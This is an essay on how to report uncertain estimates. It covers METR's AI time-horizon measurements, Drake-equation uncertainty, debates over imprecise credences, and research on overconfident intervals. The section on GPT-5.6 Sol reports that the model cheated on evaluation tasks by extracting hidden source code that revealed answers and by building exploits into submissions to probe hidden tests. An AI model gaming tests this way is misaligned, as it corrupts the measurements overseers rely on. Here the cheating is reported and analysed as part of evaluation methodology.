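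METR sometimes doubts the upper end of its own intervals. When it first measured Opus 4.5, the upper end was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. After Time Horizon 1.1 added more long tasks, the upper end fell to about 12 hours. METR's intervals can include values it considers implausible because they come from resampling, which uses no information about plausibility beyond the tasks. Someone giving a credible interval would have left those values out.

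In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. METR estimated the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. The same day, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

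METR's "at least 16 hours" was better than a single number because readers can't use a lower bound to work out how fast AI is improving. If METR had reported 20 hours, readers would have compared it with the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 and done that calculation, even though the exact figure would have rested on a handful of tasks and an assumption about the curve's shape.

METR's wording probably means that its best estimate was at or beyond the point where the suite stops giving reliable values. It can still be misread as a claim that the true horizon is almost certainly above 16 hours, which METR can't have meant, because the interval reaches down to 8.5 hours. That lower bound is the appropriate figure for a cautious minimum of the model's ability on these tasks.

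### How scoring changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published three very different estimates for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. It also built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test set.

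The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The standard rule gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which looks like an ordinary result for a strong model. Both of the other estimates fall outside that interval, one by a factor of almost seven. Every random draw behind the interval counts cheating as failure, so taking more draws would not show how much the rule matters. The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24, while the interval spans only a factor of eight.

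Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work, but it comes from tasks that take people 30 hours at most, so it reflects only how little the remaining data restrict the curve.

If a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Scoring the attempt as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. The model's honest ability probably lies between those two assumptions, so 11.3 and 270 hours are best read as the ends of a scenario spread. Which end matters more depends on the purpose. A company that wants usable code gets nothing from a faked result, so the standard rule of counting cheating as failure suits it. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried would be unwise to treat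 every cheating attempt as proof of inability.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that it wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also notes that the cheating rate can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so different instructions might have given another result.

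### Smaller choices that also move the number

The fitted curve itself can be wrong. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had just corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program. The program penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% further to the right, so their estimated horizons were too high. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. None of the earlier intervals accounted for this error, because every resample was fitted with the same penalty.

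The same analysis tries other defensible choices on Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the edge of the suite:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
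| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in their lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row gives the model credit for tasks that it failed, yet its horizon falls by three hours. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make a steep curve fit the data poorly. The program therefore fits a flatter curve, which crosses 50% at longer tasks. Without those failures, it can fit a steeper curve, which reaches 50% at shorter tasks.

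About 15% of the tasks are public, and a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, so it is reasonable to analyse the private tasks alone. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the ones that caused the difference in results. Almost all of those came from a group of five machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. METR explains the difference by saying that a few tasks can change a time horizon a lot.

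The correction for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest probably include many that are shorter than listed, which makes a model that completes them look more capable than it is. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. It can't rule out that the true horizons are anywhere from 0% to 60% lower than measured.

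As METR points out, all the results in the table are inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. That is partly luck, because the interval was not designed to cover these doubts. The results are also all below the point estimate of 12 hours, and the last is close to the bottom of the interval. This suggests that the true value is more likely to be below 12 hours than above it.

Other corrections raise the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human times and accounted for people who failed a task, whom METR excludes from its average. This raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because people who finish hard tasks tend to be quick. It isn't clear whether all the corrections together would raise or lower a strong model's horizon.

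ErnestScribbler also separates two kinds of error in the human times. Allowing for random error widened the intervals by only 14%, since errors in individual tasks tend to cancel out. Systematic error doesn't cancel out, so if METR's professionals were consistently faster or slower than typical ones, by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which supports the view that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons.

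### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. Under the formula above, it equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. In the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder gives Opus 4.5's horizons on the old suite as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11.

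That ratio isn't an error bar, because the two horizons would differ even with perfect data. A system that sometimes succeeds on five-hour tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones. But a headline that gives only the larger figure can mislead readers as badly as one that omits the interval. People who want to hand over work without checking it closely need the 80% figure, or a stricter one. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort it.

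A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR's results page lists a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which of these groups her task belongs to could predict the result much better than she could from the horizon alone.

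### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR chooses tasks that are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are hard to score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, a far wider range than the interval for any model it could measure well.

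A measured time horizon also depends on which people set the human times. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. An eight-hour horizon therefore means something like eight hours of work by a new hire, who might spend much of that time learning what an established colleague already knows.

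OpenAI's internal data give some idea of how far the results carry over to real research. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If agents fail slightly more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon on this work can't be more than a few hours.

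Horizons from METR's tests are now much longer than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is second-hand, and OpenAI may measure task length differently, so the two results don't give an exact ratio.

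In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 and 41 times longer. Those benchmark-based estimates come from converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a horizon with a rule of thumb from models that METR had tested, not from direct METR measurements. Some of the gap may come from an error in that conversion, and the difference between newcomers and experienced staff could explain a good part of the rest. Even if Naam overstated the gap fivefold, it would still be roughly seven- to eightfold, whereas the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 on Time Horizon 1.1 is only about four times its bottom.

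METR has started to test less tidy work. Its November update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests come closer to measuring the judgement that research requires, but such work is slower and harder to score than code, so evaluators may have to use fewer tasks. METR (2026) used five tasks when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September. More realistic tasks can therefore reduce doubt about what a test measures while increasing the sampling error.

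### Ranges that go beyond the calculated interval

METR has sometimes emphasized the range over the point estimate. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR put the 50% horizon between 75 and 350 minutes and added the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. This makes the sampling error harder to overlook, but the range still leaves out errors that resampling can't detect.

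In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, based on internal data it examined from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025 on Anthropic's own capability index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about 2, and it warned that the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

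Any interval calculated from the index would leave out some of METR's reasons for doubting it. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period that METR used for comparison, which would make the recent speed-up look bigger. METR gave little weight to informal staff polls in which some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because a speed-up for one person doesn't mean the whole company speeds up by the same amount.

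*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi's commentary on the investigation, labels the wider range "CI" without giving a percentage, so readers could mistake it for the index's calculated interval. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, citing confidentiality, so outsiders have no good way to judge whether 1.3 to 3 is wide enough.

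## Whether a single number claims too much

METR could have reported only that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and left out the range from 1.3 to 3. The argument that a bare "2" would have misled people has three premises:

1. The evidence leaves many values open.
2. People who see a single number will think the evidence leaves few values open.
3. An honest writer doesn't give readers an impression she knows to be false.

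If all three are true, a writer with weak evidence shouldn't publish a single number on its own. Even if an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain turned out to be correct, it would have misled people about how much anyone knew at the time.

In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) argues that policy analysts express certainty about what a policy will do when their predictions rest on unsupported assumptions or leaps of logic. Two of the six practices he describes are easy to find in estimates of the brain's computing power. *Conventional certitude* is the habit of treating a figure as accurate because everyone else does, and Carlsmith's 10^15 is close to being treated this way. *Duelling certitudes* are exact predictions that contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 conflict as single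 numbers, but they would have overlapped if each had been given a margin of a factor of 20 either way.

### Testing the premises

The range of values consistent with the evidence depends on what someone is willing to assume. Suppose a pollster writes to 1,000 people, 800 reply, and 480 of them say yes. If she assumes nothing about the 200 who didn't reply, the share of all 1,000 who would say yes could be anything from 48% to 68%. If she assumes that they are like the people who replied, it is 60%. That single number depends on an assumption she can't check with her data. Manski writes that weaker assumptions typically give bounds, and that some scientists like that bounds expose the trade-off between strong assumptions and strong findings. Many others keep to point estimates, even when the basis for them is fragile.

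The first premise is therefore true whenever an author can reach a single number only by making an assumption she can't support. It is false for many quantities, such as the number of neurons in *C. elegans*, which is 302 and needs no range.

The second premise, about readers, is less secure, because a bare power of ten already looks rough. An expert won't take "10^15" as literally as "1.37 × 10^15", and may well know the literature behind the estimate. But a round number suggests an error of at most a factor of ten or so, and many of these quantities are far more uncertain than that. The premise is most plausible for people who get the number second-hand, as readers of *GATE* get Carlsmith's 10^15.

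Few people would reject the third premise outright, but some think other considerations can outweigh it. Economists often explain misplaced certainty as researchers' response to incentives. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2020) examines the possible reasons for the practice and concludes that it has appeal in limited contexts at most. A common excuse is that decision-makers need a single number. Manski answers that they can use elementary decision theory to make reasonable policy choices from interval predictions.

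### Three objections to ranges

The argument requires a writer to prevent a false impression, but not necessarily by giving a range. She could write "10^15, but this is very uncertain". However, "very uncertain" could mean a factor of ten or a factor of a million. If she adds "it could easily be a hundred times more or less", she has given a range in words. Labels also tend to get lost when other people reuse a number, and nobody can do arithmetic with them. Someone who multiplies three numbers labelled "best guess" can't tell from the labels how far off the product might be.

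Another objection is that the ends of a range are exact numbers too, so evidence that can't support 10^15 can't support 10^13 and 10^17 either. This is a fair complaint about a range with no probability attached, which can suggest that 10^16.9 is possible and 10^17.1 is not, but it is much weaker against a credible interval. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 10^13 and 10^17, and her beliefs follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. Doubling the top of the range would raise the probability it covers only from 90% to about 92%, so she doesn't need to know exactly where the ends belong.

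A range can also hide the value its author acts on. Suppose an engineer tells her company that a project will need between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, then orders a machine that does 10^16. Her colleagues would have learned more from the order than from the range. A very wide range is also safe for its author, because it is unlikely to be wrong. She should publish both the range and the value she chose, and explain why she chose it. The value alone wouldn't be enough, because it depends on her costs as well as her beliefs. She may have ordered a machine ten times faster than she thinks the project needs because running out of computing power would be expensive. A company that could easily buy more later would want to start with a smaller machine, and it needs the range to decide how small.

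### Two honest answers that differ by a factor of 40,000

Even someone who gives a single number has to choose which one. The *median* is the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The *mean* is the average of all the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The two are nearly the same for people's heights, but they can be very far apart for quantities that are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

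A quantity is *lognormal* if its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, there is about a 68% chance that the true value is within a factor of ten of the median. For a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, the mean is about 10^(1.15 × s²) times the median:

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean |
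|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 28% |
| 1 | 14 | 12% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1% |

The mean is higher than the median because a value 100 times the median raises the average far more than a value one hundredth of the median lowers it. The exponent contains the square of the standard deviation, s, so doubling s from one order of magnitude to two quadruples the exponent.

Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still report best estimates that differ by a factor of 40,000. With a median of 10^15 FLOP/s and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, one could report the median and the other the mean, which is 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Neither would be wrong, because the two numbers are useful for different decisions. If a company pays a fixed price per unit for whatever computing power a job needs, its expected bill depends on the mean. If it wants a machine with an even chance of being fast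 enough, it should use the median.

Another weakness of the mean is that it depends heavily on outcomes that almost certainly won't happen. When the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, half of the mean comes from the top 1% of the distribution. When it is two orders, half comes from outcomes with a combined probability of about two in a million. Nobody has good evidence about events that unlikely, and a forecaster who ruled them out would halve her mean but barely change her median.

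An interval between two percentiles is much more stable than a mean. It also doesn't matter whether the forecaster thinks in FLOP/s or in powers of ten, since the 95th percentile is the same value on both scales. The mean does depend on the scale, because if she averages the exponents of a lognormal quantity and converts the result back, she gets its median, not its mean.

### What multiplying best guesses hides

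In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. There are so many stars in the galaxy that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations, but nobody has seen any sign of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from using single numbers for quantities that nobody knows. (Sandberg is also one of the authors of the 2008 brain emulation roadmap.)

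"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with a made-up example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star, and each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The natural best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance per star is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10^-44.

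Sandberg and colleagues then drew each factor at random from its range, multiplied the nine together, and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases. The single-number method underestimated that probability by more than 42 orders of magnitude. It did get the mean right, at 100 civilisations, but a few combinations of high factors produce galaxies with thousands and pull up the mean. In half of the draws, the expected number is below about nine.

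The real calculation uses the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. For six of the factors, Sandberg and colleagues use a log-uniform distribution, which makes every factor-of-ten step within the range equally likely. The medians and means in this table follow from their distributions:

| Factor | Distribution | Median | Mean |
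|---|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 10 | 21 |
| Share of stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Share of those planets where life starts | From a lognormal rate | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Share of those where intelligence evolves | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
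| Share of those that become detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10^10 | 10^6 | 5 × 10^8 |

The start of life is by far the most uncertain factor. The estimate of its rate has a median of one start per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The uncertainty is this wide because nobody knows how much suitable chemistry a young planet has, or how large a molecule must form by chance before evolution can begin. The waiting time for such a molecule could grow exponentially with its size, in which case even modest uncertainty about the size makes the rate extremely uncertain.

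Multiplying the seven medians gives about 2,000 civilisations. Multiplying the seven means gives about 27 million, which is the correct mean of N if the factors are independent. But the median of N is 0.32, and the probability that N is below 1 is 52%. Someone who used only single numbers, whether medians or means, would have been confident that the galaxy contains many civilisations. The median of 0.63 for the start of life is especially misleading. Under this distribution, life starts on either most habitable planets or almost none, with about even odds, and no single number can represent that.

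The obvious worry is that a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude guarantees the result. When Sandberg and colleagues set all the other factors to the most optimistic values in the literature, the probability that N is below 1 was still 41%. They also found that raising the median rate for the start of life by ten orders of magnitude made little difference. But both tests keep the very wide distribution, so they don't address the objection that it is too wide.

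A different calculation in the same paper avoids this problem. Published estimates of N range from 3 × 10^-4 to 10^8, and 64% of them are above 100. Sandberg and colleagues made new estimates by picking a published value for each factor at random and multiplying these values. The median was 100 and the mean 53 million, but 30% of the new estimates were below 1. Some were many orders of magnitude lower than anything in the literature, because no published estimate had combined so many pessimistic values. Each published estimate was a single number, so none showed how likely an empty galaxy was, even on assumptions that the field as a whole already took seriously.

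These are the probabilities someone should have assigned before looking for aliens. When Sandberg and colleagues account for nobody having found any, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rises from 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on what kind of search they include. A survey of 1,000 nearby stars raises it only slightly, but the absence of any sign that a civilisation has spread across the galaxy raises it a lot, if such spreading is possible.

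The same thing can happen in any estimate that multiplies uncertain factors, including the brain estimates built from synapse counts, firing rates and operations per spike. It can happen in part when a forecaster gives distributions to some inputs and fixed values to others, as in Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast.

### Whether a probability should be a range too

If a single number is too precise an estimate of the brain's computing power, a single probability such as 90% may also be too precise a statement of a forecaster's confidence. Some philosophers think a person's *credence*, or degree of belief, should sometimes be a range such as 10–80%.

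Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example that makes the view that a single number claims too much attractive, before he argues against it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Probabilities of 18%, 54% and 91% that the next object will be toothpaste all seem arbitrary. More thinking time or a bigger computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific to favour one number. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, concluded in 2005 that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

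Elga objects that such credences give no acceptable guidance on how to act. He imagines someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets on a claim H, one right after the other, and that she will learn nothing about H in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
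| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Anyone with a precise credence will avoid this mistake. If her credence in H is x, her expected gain is 15 − 25x dollars from bet A and 25x − 10 dollars from bet B. She therefore accepts A when x is below 60% and B when x is above 40%. Every value of x meets at least one of these conditions, and values between 40% and 60% meet both, so she always accepts at least one bet.

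Now suppose her credence is 10–80%. Bet A is worth $12.50 at the bottom of the range and −$5 at the top, while bet B is worth −$7.50 at the bottom and $10 at the top. Her beliefs don't settle whether either bet is good, so it seems reasonable for her to refuse A and then, a moment later, to refuse B. She ends up with nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed her $5.

She could avoid this by betting as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of the range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would have to be worth exactly $45 to her, and Elga thinks this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence can't justify a precise credence, it is hard to see how it could justify a precise price.

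Another option is to say that refusing bet A narrows her range to 60–80%, so she will then want to take bet B. Elga replies that people shouldn't change their beliefs without new evidence, just as putting on a poncho shouldn't make someone more confident of rain. The bettor might instead keep her range but plan to accept B once she has refused A. But B would then offer her the same money as if she had never been offered A, and Elga sees no reason why the earlier refusal should matter to someone who cares only about money.

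### How defenders of imprecise credences reply

Joyce's case for imprecise credences is about evidence, not betting. A defender can therefore say that Elga has found a problem with acting on unspecific evidence, and that pretending to have a precise credence doesn't make the evidence more specific. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts that refusing both bets can be rational, because he thinks a person doesn't have to use the same probability for two separate decisions. Elga doesn't find this plausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

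The more common reply is that he overlooked some decision rules. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also defends imprecise credences against him. Under one rule that works, *maximin expected utility*, a person calculates each option's average payoff at every credence in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest average is highest.

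On its own, each bet fails this test, because its lowest average is negative. But someone who knows that both are coming can reason backwards, as Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, shows:

- If she has accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5, while refusing it could leave her with a bet worth −$5. She will accept B.
- If she has refused A, accepting B could give her a bet worth −$7.50, while refusing it leaves her with $0. She will refuse B.
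- When she decides about A, she is therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so she accepts A.

She takes both bets without needing a precise credence. Elga has since conceded that his original criticisms don't apply to this rule, though he thinks it has other problems.

Mahtani raises a different doubt, that the backwards reasoning works only if the person can predict what she will do about bet B. But people's choices are unstable when they seem to have imprecise credences. Someone offered a 45-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it rains in London at midday on some date years away might accept or refuse on a whim, then do the opposite a few minutes later. If this instability is the mark of imprecise credences, people who have them can't count on following any rule next time. Mahtani doesn't claim that this refutes imprecise credences, and she thinks replies based on plans or on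 whole sequences of choices might still succeed.

For someone publishing an estimate, this dispute matters less than it might seem. Elga allows that people with the same evidence may rationally have different precise credences. So a report could say that sensible people put the chance of an event anywhere from 10% to 80%, even if he is right that each of them should settle on one number. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* also notes that people with precise and imprecise credences generally behave the same way once they have seen enough evidence.

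*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) says that an uncertain probability should be reduced to a single number, but an uncertain quantity should not. If 20% and 60% seem equally plausible as the chance of rain tomorrow, you should make a single bet on rain just as you would if you were sure the chance was 40%. A similar average for computing power would be little help in judging whether a particular machine was fast enough.

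A single probability leaves out how easily new evidence would change it. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin she knows is fair and to one that could be biased to any degree. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, she should stay at 50% for the fair coin but move to 92% for the other, assuming she initially thought every degree of bias was equally likely. A forecaster can give a precise probability and also say what evidence would change it, and by how much.

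Precise probabilities are also easier to check. A *strictly proper* scoring rule grades forecasts so that people get their best expected score only if they report what they really believe. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) builds on a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. It uses the theorem against Joyce, who has also argued that credences are rational because of how close they are to the truth. A scoring system for published forecasts therefore can't reliably reward people for giving their honest range.

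### How much accuracy forecasters lose by rounding

Even if a probability should be one number, a forecaster might not know enough to distinguish 70% from 65%. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world politics. The 380 questions covered topics such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

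The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few equal bins, rounded every forecast to the middle of its bin, and graded the forecasts again. With three bins, for example, everything above 67% became 83.3%. If the detail lost in rounding had been spurious, the rounded forecasts shouldn't have been less accurate.

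The table shows how much worse the average score became, with the median across questions in brackets:

| Forecasters | 7 bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained people working in groups | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236% (54.7%) | 562% (142%) |

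The huge percentages for superforecasters partly reflect how good their scores were to begin with. If someone gives 97% to an event that happens, her score is 0.0009. Rounding her forecast to 83.3% raises the score to 0.028, which is about 31 times worse, although both forecasts are good. Across all forecasters, rounding to seven bins lost very little accuracy.

Rounding to seven bins made ordinary forecasters' most extreme predictions, those below 14% or above 86%, slightly more accurate at the median. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. Many of these forecasters were overconfident, and rounding moved their predictions closer to 50%. Superforecasters' extreme predictions became less accurate on both scores.

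Friedman and colleagues also estimated how finely each person could divide the scale before more detail made no measurable difference. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. That is finer than most systems of words allow but much coarser than whole percentages. The forecasters seemed to sense this, since about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five. Practice, one hour of training in probability and working in a group were all associated with finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

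All of these questions were resolved during the tournament, and the average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show how useful precision is for forecasts several years ahead. People who forecast brain emulation or advanced AI are often looking decades ahead, and may never have seen a comparable forecast of their own come true or fail. The study gives no reason to think that "a 37% chance of brain emulation by 2060" is more informative than "a chance between 30% and 45%".

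## How wide a range should be

A range of 1 to 10^50 FLOP/s for doing what a human brain does is almost certainly right, but it is too wide to help anyone choose a computer. A range of 10^15 to 10^15.1 FLOP/s would help a buyer a great deal if it were right, but nothing known about the brain justifies such a narrow range.

A range is *informative* if it rules out a lot. A forecaster is *calibrated* if her ranges contain the truth as often as she claims, so if she gives 100 ranges at 90% confidence, about 90 should contain it. Calibration is a property of a set of ranges, because a single range either contains the truth or doesn't.

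A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the questions. Suppose she is asked for 90% ranges and answers "between 1 and 10^50" to nine questions out of ten and "between 1 and 2" to the tenth. About 90% of her ranges will contain the true value, but none will be useful. She should give the narrowest range that she believes has the stated probability of containing the true value.

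### How often people's ranges miss

In a study first reported in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for 98% ranges for several uncertain quantities. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports that 42% of the ranges missed the truth, when only 2% should have. The students missed this often even though Alpert and Raiffa had explained in detail how to choose each end of a range, according to *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991). Warning people that their ranges were too narrow didn't solve the problem either.

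Psychologists usually call such ranges confidence intervals, but they are really credible intervals.

Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The ranges contained the truth 43% of the time. Even the best person would have needed to make every range five times wider to be right 95% of the time, and the median person 17 times wider. Another group gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error, without a stated confidence level. Their ranges were about as wide and contained the truth 45% of the time, so asking for 95% seems to have made little difference.

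If the errors had followed a bell curve, ranges about 3.5 times wider would have contained the truth 95% of the time instead of 43%. They had to be 17 times wider because some answers were very far off. In 5.5% of cases, the truth was more than ten range-widths from the middle of the range. A forecaster who claims 95% or 98% confidence therefore has to allow for mistakes far bigger than her usual ones, and she may do better to claim only 80%.

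Still, people gave wider ranges to the questions on which they made bigger errors, with an average correlation of 0.76. They had a good idea of which answers were less reliable, but not of how far off those answers might be.

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), define *overprecision* as excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. They report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the answer less than half the time. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, questioned IT professionals and University of California San Diego students about both the IT industry and the university. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the answer about as often as the non-experts' ranges.

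How someone asks for a range makes a bigger difference. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave two separate bounds, each with 90% confidence, though both requests should produce the same range. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports Soll and Klayman's explanation that people draw on more evidence when they have to come up with each bound separately. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author quote a comparison of this kind in which 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a single range and 57% when they gave two bounds.

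In his dissertation, Haran tested a method in which people divide the whole scale of possible values into intervals and give each one a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The resulting ranges contained the truth significantly more often than ranges that people gave directly. *How To Survey Confidence* describes another procedure, in which experts give a low value, a high value and a best guess, and then say how confident they are in the range. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. That is much better than in earlier studies, although those studies used different people and questions.

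Some evidence suggests that people's ranges can also be too wide. *Wide of the Mark* found that people's beliefs about chance events with known probabilities were too spread out. This may be because people overestimate how much chance outcomes vary but underestimate how wrong their own knowledge could be. The brain's computing power isn't a chance event, so estimates of it are more like the general-knowledge questions, on which people's ranges were too narrow.

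### Why readers prefer ranges that are too narrow

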